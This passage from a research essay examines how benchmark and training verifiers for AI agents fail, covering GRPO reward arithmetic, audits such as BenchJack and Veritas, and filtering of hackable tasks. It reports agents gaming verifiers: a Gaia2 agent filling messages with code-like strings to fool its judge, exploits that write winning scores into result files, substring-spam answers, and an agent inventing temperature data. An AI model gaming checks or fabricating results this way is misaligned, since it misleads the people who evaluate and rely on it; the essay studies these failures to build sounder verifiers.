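Strict comparison of states can also fail correct work. Two correct runs rarely produce identical databases, because new records get different ids and timestamps. The usual solution is to ignore a list of fields, as in Agent-Diff. But the check then misses any damage confined to those fields, so the list should be as short as possible. Some values vary between runs but still matter, such as the serial number of a laptop that an agent has to register. The verifier has to compare such a value with the instruction for that run.

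Tasks with several valid outcomes are harder to check by final state. Li and colleagues leave them out of Thinkingbox, where each task has a single correct final state, called the golden state. This excludes, for example, a purchasing task with two equally good suppliers. The restriction keeps verdicts clear, but it means agents aren't tested on choosing between acceptable options, which office work often requires.

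Agent-Diff's assertions are more flexible because they can restrict just some fields of a new record, or require that a text contain a certain word. But looser assertions can also allow more unwanted changes. For example, an assertion that allows any new event on Friday also allows one at 3 a.m.

Other extra changes may do no harm. One of Abrich's archived AppWorld runs queued the right songs but also started playing music, which the user hadn't requested. The repaired tests accept this run, but a comparison of the complete state would reject it if that state includes the player. It isn't obvious which result is right, because a user preparing a queue for a party might not mind the music, while a user in a meeting would. The task author has to decide, and a list of authorized writes at least lets others see the decision.

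For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 tasks from four families of tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-bench. The experts disagreed with the benchmark's automatic verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. Brittle comparison of states was one of several causes, along with incorrect reference answers and checks that require a particular sequence of steps, so its own share must be less than 18.5%.

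### Model judges and side effects

A verifier often has no database to compare on a live website or in a desktop program. A language model can judge the trajectory instead, but it may have to find one unwanted click among hundreds of screenshots.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested judges on 1,373 pairs, each made up of an instruction and a recording of someone working at a computer. To obtain failures, the researchers had people record two similar tasks and then swapped the instructions, so each failed recording shows competent, complete work that doesn't quite match the request. The paper labels a failure a "bad side effect" if the recording achieves the intended goal but causes harm, risk or unwanted consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 judged one 195-step example a success even though the person had also published changelog text that the instruction hadn't asked for.

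According to Abrich, the best judge in this category was GPT-5.5, run through the coding tool Codex, and it identified only 24.1% of the 232 side-effect failures as such. A judge gets credit only if it rejects the recording and names the right type of mistake, so GPT-5.5 may have rejected some of the others but mislabeled the mistake.

The harder part of the benchmark contains 301 failures, 107 of them with side effects. GPT-5.5 rejected 90.0% of the 301, so it accepted only about 30. Even if all 30 were side-effect failures, it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107, or 72%. GPT-5.5 usually noticed that something was wrong but misidentified the problem.

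This makes it more useful for pass-or-fail verdicts than the 24.1% figure suggests, but no more useful for telling a developer what an agent damaged. Because it is strict, it also rejected 28% of the correct recordings in the same set. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected slightly fewer correct recordings but accepted about a quarter of the failures.

Judges miss side effects partly because they often work from a rubric, a list of criteria derived from the instruction. A rubric for "buy this camera" would cover the model and the price, but probably not extended warranties. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, argue that no rubric written in advance can list every way a task might go wrong. After scoring the rubric, their verifier therefore rechecks the trajectory only for unrequested actions with material consequences. Buying an unwanted warranty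 would almost always make the attempt a failure, but it would lower the separate score for how well the agent worked only in proportion to the damage.

On sets of 140 and 106 trajectories, the complete verifier passed 1% and 8% of the trajectories that people judged failures. It also failed about a third of those that people judged successful. These rates cover all kinds of mistakes, so they don't show how many side effects the extra pass catches. The extra pass also can't detect a change that appears in neither the screenshots nor the recorded actions, such as an email that the website sends in the background.

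## What training on a weak check teaches

An agent trained on a weak check can get steadily better at passing the check without getting better at the task, because reinforcement learning rewards every pass, whether or not the agent did the task.

### From a pass to an update

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares several attempts at the same task. One round has four steps:

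1. The model attempts the task several times from the same initial state.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

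Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the invoice task, and the verifier only checks that the archive holds seven files. Two attempts do the whole job, two put seven empty files in the archive, and four fail the check. Half of the attempts pass, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. A perfect verifier would pass only the two attempts that did the whole job, for a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

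| Attempts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest successes | 1 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 2 hollow passes | 1 | +1 | −0.58 |
| 4 failures | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

Training on a weak check reinforces attempts that pass without completing the task, and it reinforces real successes less than it should. The standard method assigns an attempt's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, so the update also reinforces whatever else the model did in a passing attempt. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if all eight archives are full of empty files.

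Even when honest and hollow passes get equal advantages, one can crowd out the other during training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a simplified model of GRPO in which several kinds of correct solution get the same reward. The kind that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. The same should apply to a hollow pass that the verifier always accepts, since the update depends only on the reward. This makes weak checks especially risky, because a half-trained model may produce the easy wrong outcome more often than the right one. Training can't reinforce a shortcut, though, if the model never tries it.

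A penalty on long attempts could further favor hollow passes. The AI company Reflection used one to train its open-weight model Beam, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). When two attempts have the same correctness reward, the shorter one scores higher, and on a task with a weak check, that will often be the hollow pass.

### Random and systematic errors

The harm from false positives depends heavily on whether the model can learn to cause them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls an error random if it doesn't depend on the task or the attempt, apart from whether the attempt is correct. For example, if a verifier passes one in five wrong attempts at random, the model can't learn which ones will pass. A systematic error depends on something in the task or the attempt, such as the number of files in a folder. If the verifier wrongly passes attempts that leave seven files there,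 the model can learn to create seven files.

Rad and colleagues' analysis covers random errors. On average, a correct attempt gets a reward equal to the verifier's true-positive rate (TPR), and a wrong attempt gets one equal to the false-positive rate (FPR). If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantage of correct attempts exceeds that of wrong attempts by

(TPR − FPR) / σ.

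Training makes correct attempts more common as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. If the two are equal, the model drifts, and if the FPR is higher, wrong attempts come to dominate. Training with a verifier that passes 70% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones would still lead to the right policy, only more slowly. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate". They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. Its accuracy rose when the TPR was higher and fell when the FPR was higher, as predicted.

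Real training runs are finite, though, and those with noisy rewards often produce worse models. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues' model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. When the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false positives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that such a gap persisted when two small models training on school mathematics were given more computing power, in the form of more attempts per question.

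Noise also affects some models more than others. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by only about four points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the true positive rate was still well above the false positive rate.

Because weak checks make systematic errors, the average advantage of wrong attempts can be negative even when training encourages some of them. In the invoice example, the verifier passes both correct attempts and two of the six wrong ones, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 33%. The six wrong attempts have an average advantage of −1/3, which combines +1 for each of the two hollow passes with −1 for each of the four plain failures. Training will tend to replace the plain failures with hollow passes, and as it does so, the FPR will rise toward 100%.

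### Plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The exact answers are known, so the researchers could plant an error in the verifier and still measure the model's true accuracy. With an accurate verifier, the two small models they used improved from about 20% to about 90% accuracy.

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, while the other, OLMo, learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic.

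False positives did more damage. In one series of runs, the verifier accepted any output that contained a particular word. OLMo's accuracy was 85.6% under a clean verifier, but it stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The results differed because the model began an ordinary worked solution with "Certainly", while "python" led it to write some code and then make up the code's output.

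The researchers measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. A trigger with a positive value tends to accompany correct answers. Together with how common the trigger is before training, this largely explains the outcome:

| Trigger before training | Positive conditional advantage | Negative conditional advantage |
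|---|---|---|
| Common | Plateau | Collapse |
| Rare | Can spread and cause a plateau | Usually dies out |

Some weak checks for agents resemble the "Certainly" case. If a text search accepts a commented-out line, an agent can add the comment and still do the work properly. Filling an archive with empty files is more like the "python" case, because it replaces the work. The comparison is only suggestive, since the experiments used single answers to arithmetic problems rather than agents.

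The verifier that accepted wrong numbers near the right answer caused a plateau when it accepted them on both sides of the answer. When it accepted wrong numbers on only one side, either above or below, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse. The researchers suspect that this taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using an accurate verifier for some training steps helped. Using it for one step in ten mostly fixed the runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but the run that would have collapsed required it for one step in two. Even with these accurate steps, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

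Whether a model finds a shortcut can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model judge graded answers to math problems. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted.

### Flawed verifiers in real training

Planted triggers are designed to be easy to learn, and naturally occurring errors can be milder. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on code with test suites that accept some wrong programs. The share of false positives didn't grow in any of the three sets of runs, and it shrank in one. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could have identified beforehand, a pattern that an average over all tasks would hide.

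The most direct evidence on agents comes from *Dose–response of verifier flaws in synthetic agentic RL environments*, an anonymous submission to the 2027 ICLR conference. The study made some of the training verifiers too permissive and then measured the agent's true capability. Abrich reports that capability fell by 7 points when half of the verifiers were too permissive. That figure doesn't show how the loss grows with the share of flawed verifiers, or which kinds of weak check cause most of it.

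Yao and colleagues provide less direct evidence from terminal tasks. They trained one 8-billion-parameter agent on about 3,500 TMax tasks that had passed their filters, and another on 3,500 random TMax tasks. The model averaged 12.5 points on four terminal benchmarks before this training, 17.7 after training on the random tasks, and 19.4 after training on the filtered ones. It therefore improved a good deal even when trained on a collection full of defective tasks.

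The 1.7-point difference doesn't isolate the harm from weak checks, because the filters also removed impossible tasks and tasks with other defects, and the better agent's training included a penalty for repetitive commands. On one of the four benchmarks, the agent trained on random tasks did slightly better.

An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how partial credit can lead an agent to learn a shortcut. Half of the reward depended on the share of tests passed, and the other half was a bonus for passing them all, so an agent that passed four of five tests would get 0.4 out of 1. One agent improved on the training tasks but got worse on other benchmarks, and its outputs became shorter. They conclude that it had learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task finished.

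When they started from a model already trained on a wider range of examples, the same reward improved its performance on the other benchmarks. They argue that a model with the necessary skills is less likely to take shortcuts. This fits Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which the solution that is more common at the start tends to become dominant.

### The Gaia2 agent that misled its judge

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report that an agent learned to exploit an early version of the benchmark's verifier when they used it for reinforcement learning. Agents in Gaia2 use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. The verifier compares each action that changes something with an expected action. It requires an exact match for values such as ids and uses a language model to judge free text.

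The problem arose in search tasks, where the agent answers questions such as which city most of the user's friends live in. Only the agent's final message counts in these tasks, so the verdict depends on the judge. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code-like strings. In one example, it said it had counted the user's calendar events and then wrote a long series of nested conditions instead of a name. The message contained no usable answer, but the judge accepted it.

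The agent only sent a message, so it gamed the verifier rather than tampering with it. Froger and colleagues repaired the verifier by adding a check of the message's style, using the same check for every task. In later experiments, this check stopped the exploit and they saw no further reward hacking.

They also compared the verifier's verdicts with human ones on 450 trajectories, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. But those trajectories came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from an agent trained against this verifier. Such an agent would have many chances to find incorrect attempts that the verifier passes.

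### How Reflection filtered Beam's terminal tasks

Reflection tried to remove hackable tasks before training Beam. Across all subjects, it reduced a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million. The terminal tasks came from vendors and Reflection's own generator, since the public collections it looked at weren't good enough. The filters included the following:

- The reference solution had to get full reward in five out of five attempts, and a no-op had to get zero in five out of five.
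- A model judge ran more than 15 quality checks, for example on whether the verifier tested the requirements in the instruction.
- A strong model had to solve the task within a set number of attempts, and a judge examined its successful attempts for reward hacking.
- An adversarial agent with a list of known hacks tried to get full reward for an incorrect or insufficient solution. Reflection dropped every task on which it succeeded.

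The no-op test alone would have excluded the 23 τ²-bench tasks on which an agent gets full marks for doing nothing. The adversarial agent can catch subtler problems, but it may miss some. Beam's training produced over 100 million attempts across all subjects, so the model had far more opportunities than the adversarial agent to come across a hack. Reflection therefore kept inspecting attempts during training and removed tasks when it saw new hacks. It also moved the verifier to a separate environment from the agent's to guard against tampering.

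Reflection applied similar reasoning to mathematics and science questions and removed those with easily guessed answers, such as yes-or-no questions. It argues that such questions can teach a model to guess instead of working out the answer.

The account of the terminal tasks doesn't include how many tasks each filter removed or how Beam would have turned out without the filters. The filters mainly target attempts that pass without doing the task. A verifier that ignores side effects could pass every filter, because it accepts the reference solution, rejects a no-op and may give no reward to incomplete work.

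### Side effects that leave the reward unchanged

Suppose four of eight attempts at a payment task pass, but one of the four sends a request twice and the verifier misses the duplicate. All four get an advantage of +1, so the reward neither favors that attempt over the other three nor penalizes the duplicate.

Abrich applied this reasoning to AppWorld's duplicate payment request, which passes because the tests don't count new requests. Three published training methods calculate their rewards from these tests:

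- CANOPY gives a reward of 1 if every test passes.
- Entropy-Preserving RL uses the share of tests that pass.
- ProCredit rewards passing every test and adds credit for progress on tests that failed at the start.

The duplicate passes the same tests as the correct run, so all three formulas give it the same maximum reward. Each method's developers report training on 90 AppWorld tasks. The released training set has that many tasks and includes the three payment tasks. Abrich worked out the rewards from the formulas and didn't train an agent, so the result is not evidence that any of the three methods produced agents that send duplicates.

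Duplicate calls can also become more or less common even when attempts with and without them earn the same reward. In Rad and colleagues' simplified model, training favors the more common of two equally rewarded behaviors, so rare duplicates would tend to fade and common ones would tend to spread. A length penalty would slightly discourage the extra call. Real agents may behave differently, because attempts with and without a duplicate share nearly all their steps.

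A side effect that saves work, such as moving all 40 invoices to the archive, is more worrying than a duplicate request. If the verifier accepts both the shortcut and the correct solution, training may well favor the shortcut.

Abrich knows of no study that tests whether agents discover side-effect loopholes during training. He proposes training one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, with equal computing power, and counting the duplicates each produces. The comparison is necessary because duplicates could become more common in both runs if the agents just attempt more payments.

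## How reviewers find weak checks

A reviewer can look for weak checks by reading the verifier's code, checking its results on attempts already known to be right or wrong, and examining the runs it has passed. Reading the code comes first because it requires no agent or working environment.

### Five questions for reading a verifier

Suppose the author of the invoice task has replaced the five naive checks with a better verifier. It looks at all the invoices in both folders when the agent stops, works out which are more than 30 days overdue, and passes the attempt if:

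- report.csv lists exactly the ids of the overdue invoices,
- the total in the report equals the sum of their amounts,
- the archive contains a file for each listed id.

This looks sound, but a reviewer should ask five questions about it.

Reviewers can test whether the initial state already passes the check. The invoice task's initial state does not pass, because there is no report and seven invoices are overdue. τ²-bench tasks that require a refusal have this weakness, since their database should stay unchanged.

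Reviewers can find a weak check by looking for the easiest outcome that passes it. In a task about overdue invoices, for example, an agent can use two commands to delete all 40 invoices and write a report with no ids and a total of zero. With no invoices left, none is overdue, so the empty list and the zero are both "correct" and the archive needs no files.

The shortcut works because the verifier calculates the expected answer from files that the agent can change. To find such problems, a reviewer goes through everything the verifier reads and marks what the agent could have written. Wang and colleagues also recommend asking, for each input to the scoring code, what would happen if the agent controlled it. In this task, reading the invoices from a stored copy of the initial state removes the shortcut.

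Which requirement has no check? The reviewer splits the instruction into separate requirements and notes which line of code enforces each one.

| Requirement | What the repaired verifier checks |
|---|---|
| List the overdue invoices | The complete list of ids |
| Give their total | The exact amount |
| Move the originals to the archive | Only that files with the right names are there |
| Change nothing else | Nothing |

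Seven empty files with the right names would still pass, and so would copies that leave the originals in place.

The reviewer also asks which changes the verifier would miss. This time the reviewer starts from the environment instead of the instruction, lists everything the agent could alter, and crosses out what the verifier compares. In this task, that leaves the other 33 invoices and the text inside the seven archived ones. The reviewer had already found this gap with the previous question, because the instruction says to change nothing else. Most instructions don't say that, so the reviewer can find the gap only by listing the possible changes.

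### The checklist items on strings and states

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers much of the same material. They compiled it from 17 widely used benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience. Three of its items are specific to substring matching and three to state comparison.

| Item | What it requires | Related question |
|---|---|---|
| O.b.1 | The string check handles negations such as "not" | Cheapest outcome |
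| O.b.2 | Listing all possible answers doesn't pass | Cheapest outcome |
| O.b.3 | The answer is too complex to guess | Cheapest outcome |
| O.g.1 | The expected states include every state that a successful attempt can reach | None (it prevents false rejections) |
| O.g.2 | The comparison covers relevant and irrelevant state | Missing checks and unseen changes |
| O.g.3 | The expected state is too complex to reach with a trivial change | Initial state and cheapest outcome |

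None of the six items covers who produced the evidence, so a state check could satisfy them all and still rely on a price that the agent typed in. Zhu and colleagues also score a benchmark one or zero on each item, so a zero doesn't show how many tasks the fault affects.

Some of the 30 yes-or-no questions in Wang and colleagues' checklist are close to ordinary code review. The reviewer checks, for example, that the program calls its validation functions and doesn't silently leave crashed tasks out of the average. In MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, Wang and colleagues found code that catches any error during scoring and returns no score, and later code doesn't treat the missing score as a failure. A submission in the right format but with invalid values can therefore avoid being recorded as a failure. A reviewer can easily see this fault by reading the code, but a test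 would reveal it only if someone thought to submit invalid values.

Reading a verifier's code has two practical limits. The code can be long. The 82 *Agents' Last Exam* verifiers that Zhang and colleagues audited contain about 43,000 lines, or more than 500 each on average. An apparent hole in one function may also be closed by another check that runs earlier, so reviewers have to submit a wrong outcome to settle whether it passes.

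### Attempts with known verdicts

To find weak checks, reviewers build a set of candidates, which are attempts they know to be right or wrong without running the verifier. Five types of candidate are especially useful.

| Candidate | Correct verdict | What the opposite verdict shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | The verifier, the solution or the test environment is broken |
| No-op | Fail | An agent gets credit for doing nothing |
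| Near-miss | Fail | The verifier misses a required step or value |
| Harmless variant | Pass | The verifier rejects correct work |
| Correct run of another task | Fail | The verifier ignores what distinguishes the two tasks |

A wrong verdict proves that the verifier has a problem, but reviewers can conclude little from a correct verdict beyond that one candidate. The verifier may even have rejected a near-miss for the wrong reason, such as an unexpected timestamp. Testing a harmless variant helps rule this out, because a verifier that fails anything unfamiliar will fail the variant too.

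The form of the reference solution affects how easily a reviewer can make near-misses. In τ²-bench, the solution is a list of actions, so a program can leave out a step or change a value. In the terminal benchmarks, the solution is a script, and cutting it short or damaging its output doesn't always produce a wrong result.

The same problem came up on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues took the reference patch for each of 106 tasks and removed one line at a time. On 50 tasks, at least one of these patches still got full marks, but on at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was a comment or documentation. Removing a whole block of changes was a fairer test, and an incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider DeepSWE's verifiers the strongest official ones they examined.

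Near-misses are most informative when they target the limits written into a verifier. In the *Agents' Last Exam* audit, a model read each verifier, listed its limits, and wrote one candidate just outside each limit and another just inside it. In the invoice task, a good near-miss would be a report that includes an invoice exactly 30 days overdue, because it fails only if the verifier's limit is "more than 30" rather than "at least 30".

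Harmless variants take more imagination to design. No task rejected any of Zhang and colleagues' harmless variants on τ²-bench, but this is only mildly reassuring because those variants just added something inconsequential, such as an extra lookup. Yin and colleagues used a wider range. Of their 1,344 variants, 840 changed only the presentation, and the other 504 reached a correct result through a different implementation or sequence of steps.

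They also found why model-written verifiers so often reject such alternatives. One verifier for a retail task identified office products by a keyword list that omitted headphones, and it rejected all nine correct solutions. For eight of the 16 faulty verifiers they examined, the model had tested only solutions that the verifier's unjustified condition already allowed. People can make the same mistake, so it is safer to derive variants from the instruction than from the code.

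*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,301 tasks in professional engineering software, where two very different designs can both meet the requirements. The team tested its verifiers on reference solutions, alternative valid solutions and deliberately flawed submissions.

When many tasks come from one template, reviewers can easily test a check on a correct run of another task. Suppose a second invoice task asks for invoices more than 60 days overdue. Its correct run leaves a well-formed report and a tidy archive, so it would pass any check that tests only the format. Abrich's audit included such swapped runs. The reviewer must first confirm that the two tasks have different answers. If no invoice is between 31 and 60 days overdue, the swapped run is correct and should pass.

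### Veritas's certification gates

A set of candidates can be faulty too, so Zhang and colleagues put theirs through five gates. They call a task certified if it passes all the gates they ran on its benchmark.

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. The verifier accepts at least one candidate and rejects at least one, which rules out a verifier that always gives the same verdict.
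3. When the researchers delete one check from the verifier, the verdict on some candidate changes.
4. Whenever a verdict differs from the intended one, a person decides whether the candidate or the verifier is at fault. Nobody may simply drop the candidate.
5. Three runs of the verifier on the same candidates give the same verdicts.

The adjudication in gate 4 uncovers weak predicates because it confirms that a candidate the verifier accepted is really wrong. Deleting a check instead tests the candidates. If removing the comparison of totals changes no verdict, the reviewer needs a candidate with a wrong total. If the author forgot a requirement, there is no check to delete, so the invoice verifier could pass the deletion gate without checking the other 33 invoices.

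Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on two benchmarks and certified 89 of 146 τ²-bench tasks and 138 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The other two SWE-bench tasks gave different verdicts when repeated. The SWE-bench tasks had fewer opportunities to fail, so their higher certification rate doesn't show that SWE-bench has much better verifiers. Each SWE-bench task had at most three candidates: the reference patch, an empty patch and the reference patch without one added line. The candidates for τ²-bench tasks included near-misses built from the individual steps and values of the reference solution.

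Zhang and colleagues did not do the deletion test or the repeated runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 or TB-Science. Certification means less on these benchmarks because nobody tested whether the candidates exercise every check.

### What VerifierBench adds

Yin and colleagues' screening procedure, Verifier4Verifier, consists of six checks that largely overlap with the five gates. It goes further in three ways.

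It records the exact contents of the candidate and which version of the verifier produced each verdict. Without this record, someone who repairs a verifier halfway through an audit can end up mixing results from two versions.

It also tests the candidates against an imaginary verifier that accepts only the reference solution. If the candidates were just the reference solution and many wrong attempts, this verifier would pass all the other tests, so the candidates must include at least one valid variant that it wrongly rejects.

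The most useful addition to a review is a search for pairs of candidates that the verifier can't distinguish but that should get opposite verdicts. For example, a verifier that checks only the database can't distinguish a proper refusal from doing nothing, because both can leave the database unchanged. Rewriting the code won't fix this, because the verifier needs different evidence.

The screening removed 45 of the 267 tasks that Yin and colleagues started with. Most were the Terminal-Bench tasks whose test summaries counted skipped tests as passes. In five more, from the function-calling benchmark BFCL, the answer keys conflicted with the rules on which default values an agent may leave out.

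The remaining 222 tasks passed all six checks, and their verifiers gave the intended verdict on all 4,993 candidates. Yin and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't prove the verdicts are correct, because someone who misreads a requirement can write the wrong label and approve a verifier with the same mistake.

### Why the reference and the no-op are not enough

Many developers test only the reference solution and the no-op. ERP-Bench, by Rana and Ivanov, passes both tests on all 300 tasks. A benchmark that fails either test clearly has a problem, but passing both is not sufficient, for two reasons.

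The no-op violates many requirements at once, so a single working check can be enough to reject it. The verifiers for hard ERP-Bench tasks contain about 123 checks on average. If 122 of them always passed, the no-op would still fail as long as the last check rejected it, and the reference solution would still pass. Nothing suggests that ERP-Bench's checks are this bad, but running the no-op and the reference solution wouldn't reveal the problem if they were. The 33 τ²-bench tasks that accept near-misses also pass both tests.

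The reference solution and the verifier can also share a mistake. Rana and Ivanov generate both from one specification, along with the instruction and the starting data, which keeps them consistent. But if the specification treats a supplier's delivery time of ten working days as ten calendar days, the reference solution will order too late and the verifier will pass it.

Rana and Ivanov also have a language model compare the instruction, the starting data, the reference solution, the verifier and the specification. This can catch errors made in translating one into another, but if a rule is wrong in all five, they won't disagree, and someone who knows the business has to notice the mistake. Ten ERP practitioners spent about 20 hours in interviews and another 20 reviewing early tasks. That isn't much for a benchmark with 29 types of workflow, although each correction applies to every task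 of its type.

### How many model-written findings hold up

Reading thousands of lines is tedious, so several teams have used language models to do it. Zhang and colleagues' audit of *Agents' Last Exam* is a good test of this approach because they tracked the findings through several rounds of review.

One model, the auditor, read the verifiers and reported suspected defects. The researchers then checked that each finding cited real code. A second model, the refuter, received only the finding and the source code and tried to refute the finding, for instance by showing that another check would catch the problem or that the behavior was intended. Any doubt counted against the finding. Finally, the researchers ran a counterexample where they could.

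| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Reported by the auditor | 723 |
| Cite code that exists | 715 |
| Survive the refuter | 158 |
| Executed | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |

Only 5% of the original findings were confirmed, but this doesn't mean the other 95% were false. Of the 70 executed findings, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment, and one failed to run. The other 38 gave clear results, with 36 findings confirmed and two refuted. A finding that survived the refuter and could be properly tested was therefore almost always right.

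The auditor was also better at reading code than the steep drop suggests. Of the findings that didn't survive, 83% were dropped because the behavior was intended or the severity overstated, and only 4% because the auditor had misread the code or invented numbers. The difficult part was deciding what counts as a defect. For example, a verifier can reasonably ignore row order in a list of overdue invoices, but ignoring it in a ranking is a serious gap.

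The refuter cuts the findings to review from about nine per verifier to two. It probably discards some real defects, since it rejected findings on any doubt and nobody executed the rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the auditor on a correct verifier and on one with a planted defect, and it classified both correctly, but two verifiers are far too few to estimate how many defects it misses.

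### BenchJack's near-perfect scores

BenchJack, an auditing system by Wang and colleagues, has a coding agent carry out the entire audit. The agent maps how a benchmark runs and scores attempts, searches the code for eight types of flaw, and then builds an exploit meant to score as highly as possible without solving any task. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them.

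These scores are strong evidence that the benchmarks are insecure, but the main flaws behind the exploits show that we can't learn much about weak predicates from the scores.

| Main flaws behind the exploit | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The agent shares an environment with the verifier, or the verifier trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld |
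| The verifier executes code supplied by the agent | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Leaked answers and weak string matching | WebArena |
| Leaked answers and gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench |

Most of the exploits in the first two rows are tampering or close to it. In FrontierSWE, for example, the agent can write a winning score into the file that the benchmark later reads the result from. This exploit would work even if the success predicate were perfect. Only WebArena and MLE-bench have a weak predicate among their main flaws, and both also leak answers.

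This doesn't show that the other eight benchmarks have strong predicates, though. BenchJack searches for the highest score, so once it finds a flaw that lets it pass every task, it gains little by exploiting a loose check in a single task. Wang and colleagues found that most flaws affect either one task or the whole benchmark, and that gaps in scoring logic are numerous but usually have to be exploited one at a time. An audit that aims for a high total score will therefore understate these gaps.

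Wang and colleagues' clearest example of a weak check is WebArena's substring matching. An agent can answer every question with the numbers from 0 to 999 followed by "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a". This reply passes any substring check whose reference answer is one of those words or numbers. Wang and colleagues still place weak string matching among the less severe types of flaw, because whether an agent can exploit it depends on the task.

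Of the 219 flaws, only those used in a working exploit are confirmed. The others depend on the model's analysis of the code. The refuter rejected many findings in the *Agents' Last Exam* audit, so the 219 flaws are better treated as places to investigate than as proven defects.

### Reading the runs that passed

Once agents have attempted a benchmark, reviewers can also read the passing runs and check whether each agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with outliers. If an agent solves only the difficult tasks, it may have found a shortcut in them.

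Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI did this on a much larger scale in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, reviewing 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. A program first flagged suspicious actions, such as searches of a project's version history. A model judge then read every run, flagged or not, and a second judge challenged its verdict. When the two disagreed, another model decided.

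A pass counted as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against it. The judges called the other passes unearned and divided them into two groups. They classed a pass as a violation if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific trick and had affected, or meant to affect, its grade. The rest lacked such evidence, often because the verifier had accepted poor work.

The division therefore depends mainly on intent. An agent commits a violation if it exploits a weak check deliberately, but not if it does so by accident. Two runs on MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark with a model judge, show how small the difference can be.

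In both cases, the verifier passed an answer containing facts that no tool had returned. In one, the agent's request for past temperatures returned an error, so the agent made up three values, attributed them to Japan's weather agency and used one in the calculation that the judge graded. Luo and colleagues count this as a violation. In the other, a web page loaded only its introduction, but the agent claimed to have found an artwork at number 17 on the page's list and added an unsupported gallery number. They count this pass as unearned but not as a violation, because nothing shows that the false claims led to it.

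Adding up their counts for all models gives the following totals. A task counts once for each model that passed it.

| Benchmark | Passed tasks | Violations | Other unearned passes | Unearned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 458 | 138 | 35 | 38% |
| SWE Atlas (test writing) | 312 | 15 | 7 | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 559 | 22 | 6 | 5% |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,937 | 9 | 52 | 3% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 125 | 12 | 17 | 23% |

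In most of the SWE-bench Pro violations, agents copied the official fix from the project's version history, which is a leaked answer rather than a weak check. On the two benchmarks that aren't mainly about code, MCP-Atlas and *Agents' Last Exam*, most of the unearned passes lack proof of deliberate exploitation. The second column of unearned passes also includes suspicious runs with inconclusive evidence, so it isn't a count of weak checks.

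The rates on these two benchmarks vary a lot between models. To make the comparison fair, Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company only on tasks that all of them had passed. On MCP-Atlas, between 0.5% and 5.4% of each model's passes were unearned. On *Agents' Last Exam*, the range was 4% to 48%, but each rate is based on just 21 or 24 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate, with ten unearned passes out of 21. Eight of the 21 passes were unearned but not violations, a share with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 59%.

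### How far the judges' verdicts can be trusted

To validate the judges, two of the researchers independently labeled 39 runs. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87%. That sounds good, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.25. On this scale, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

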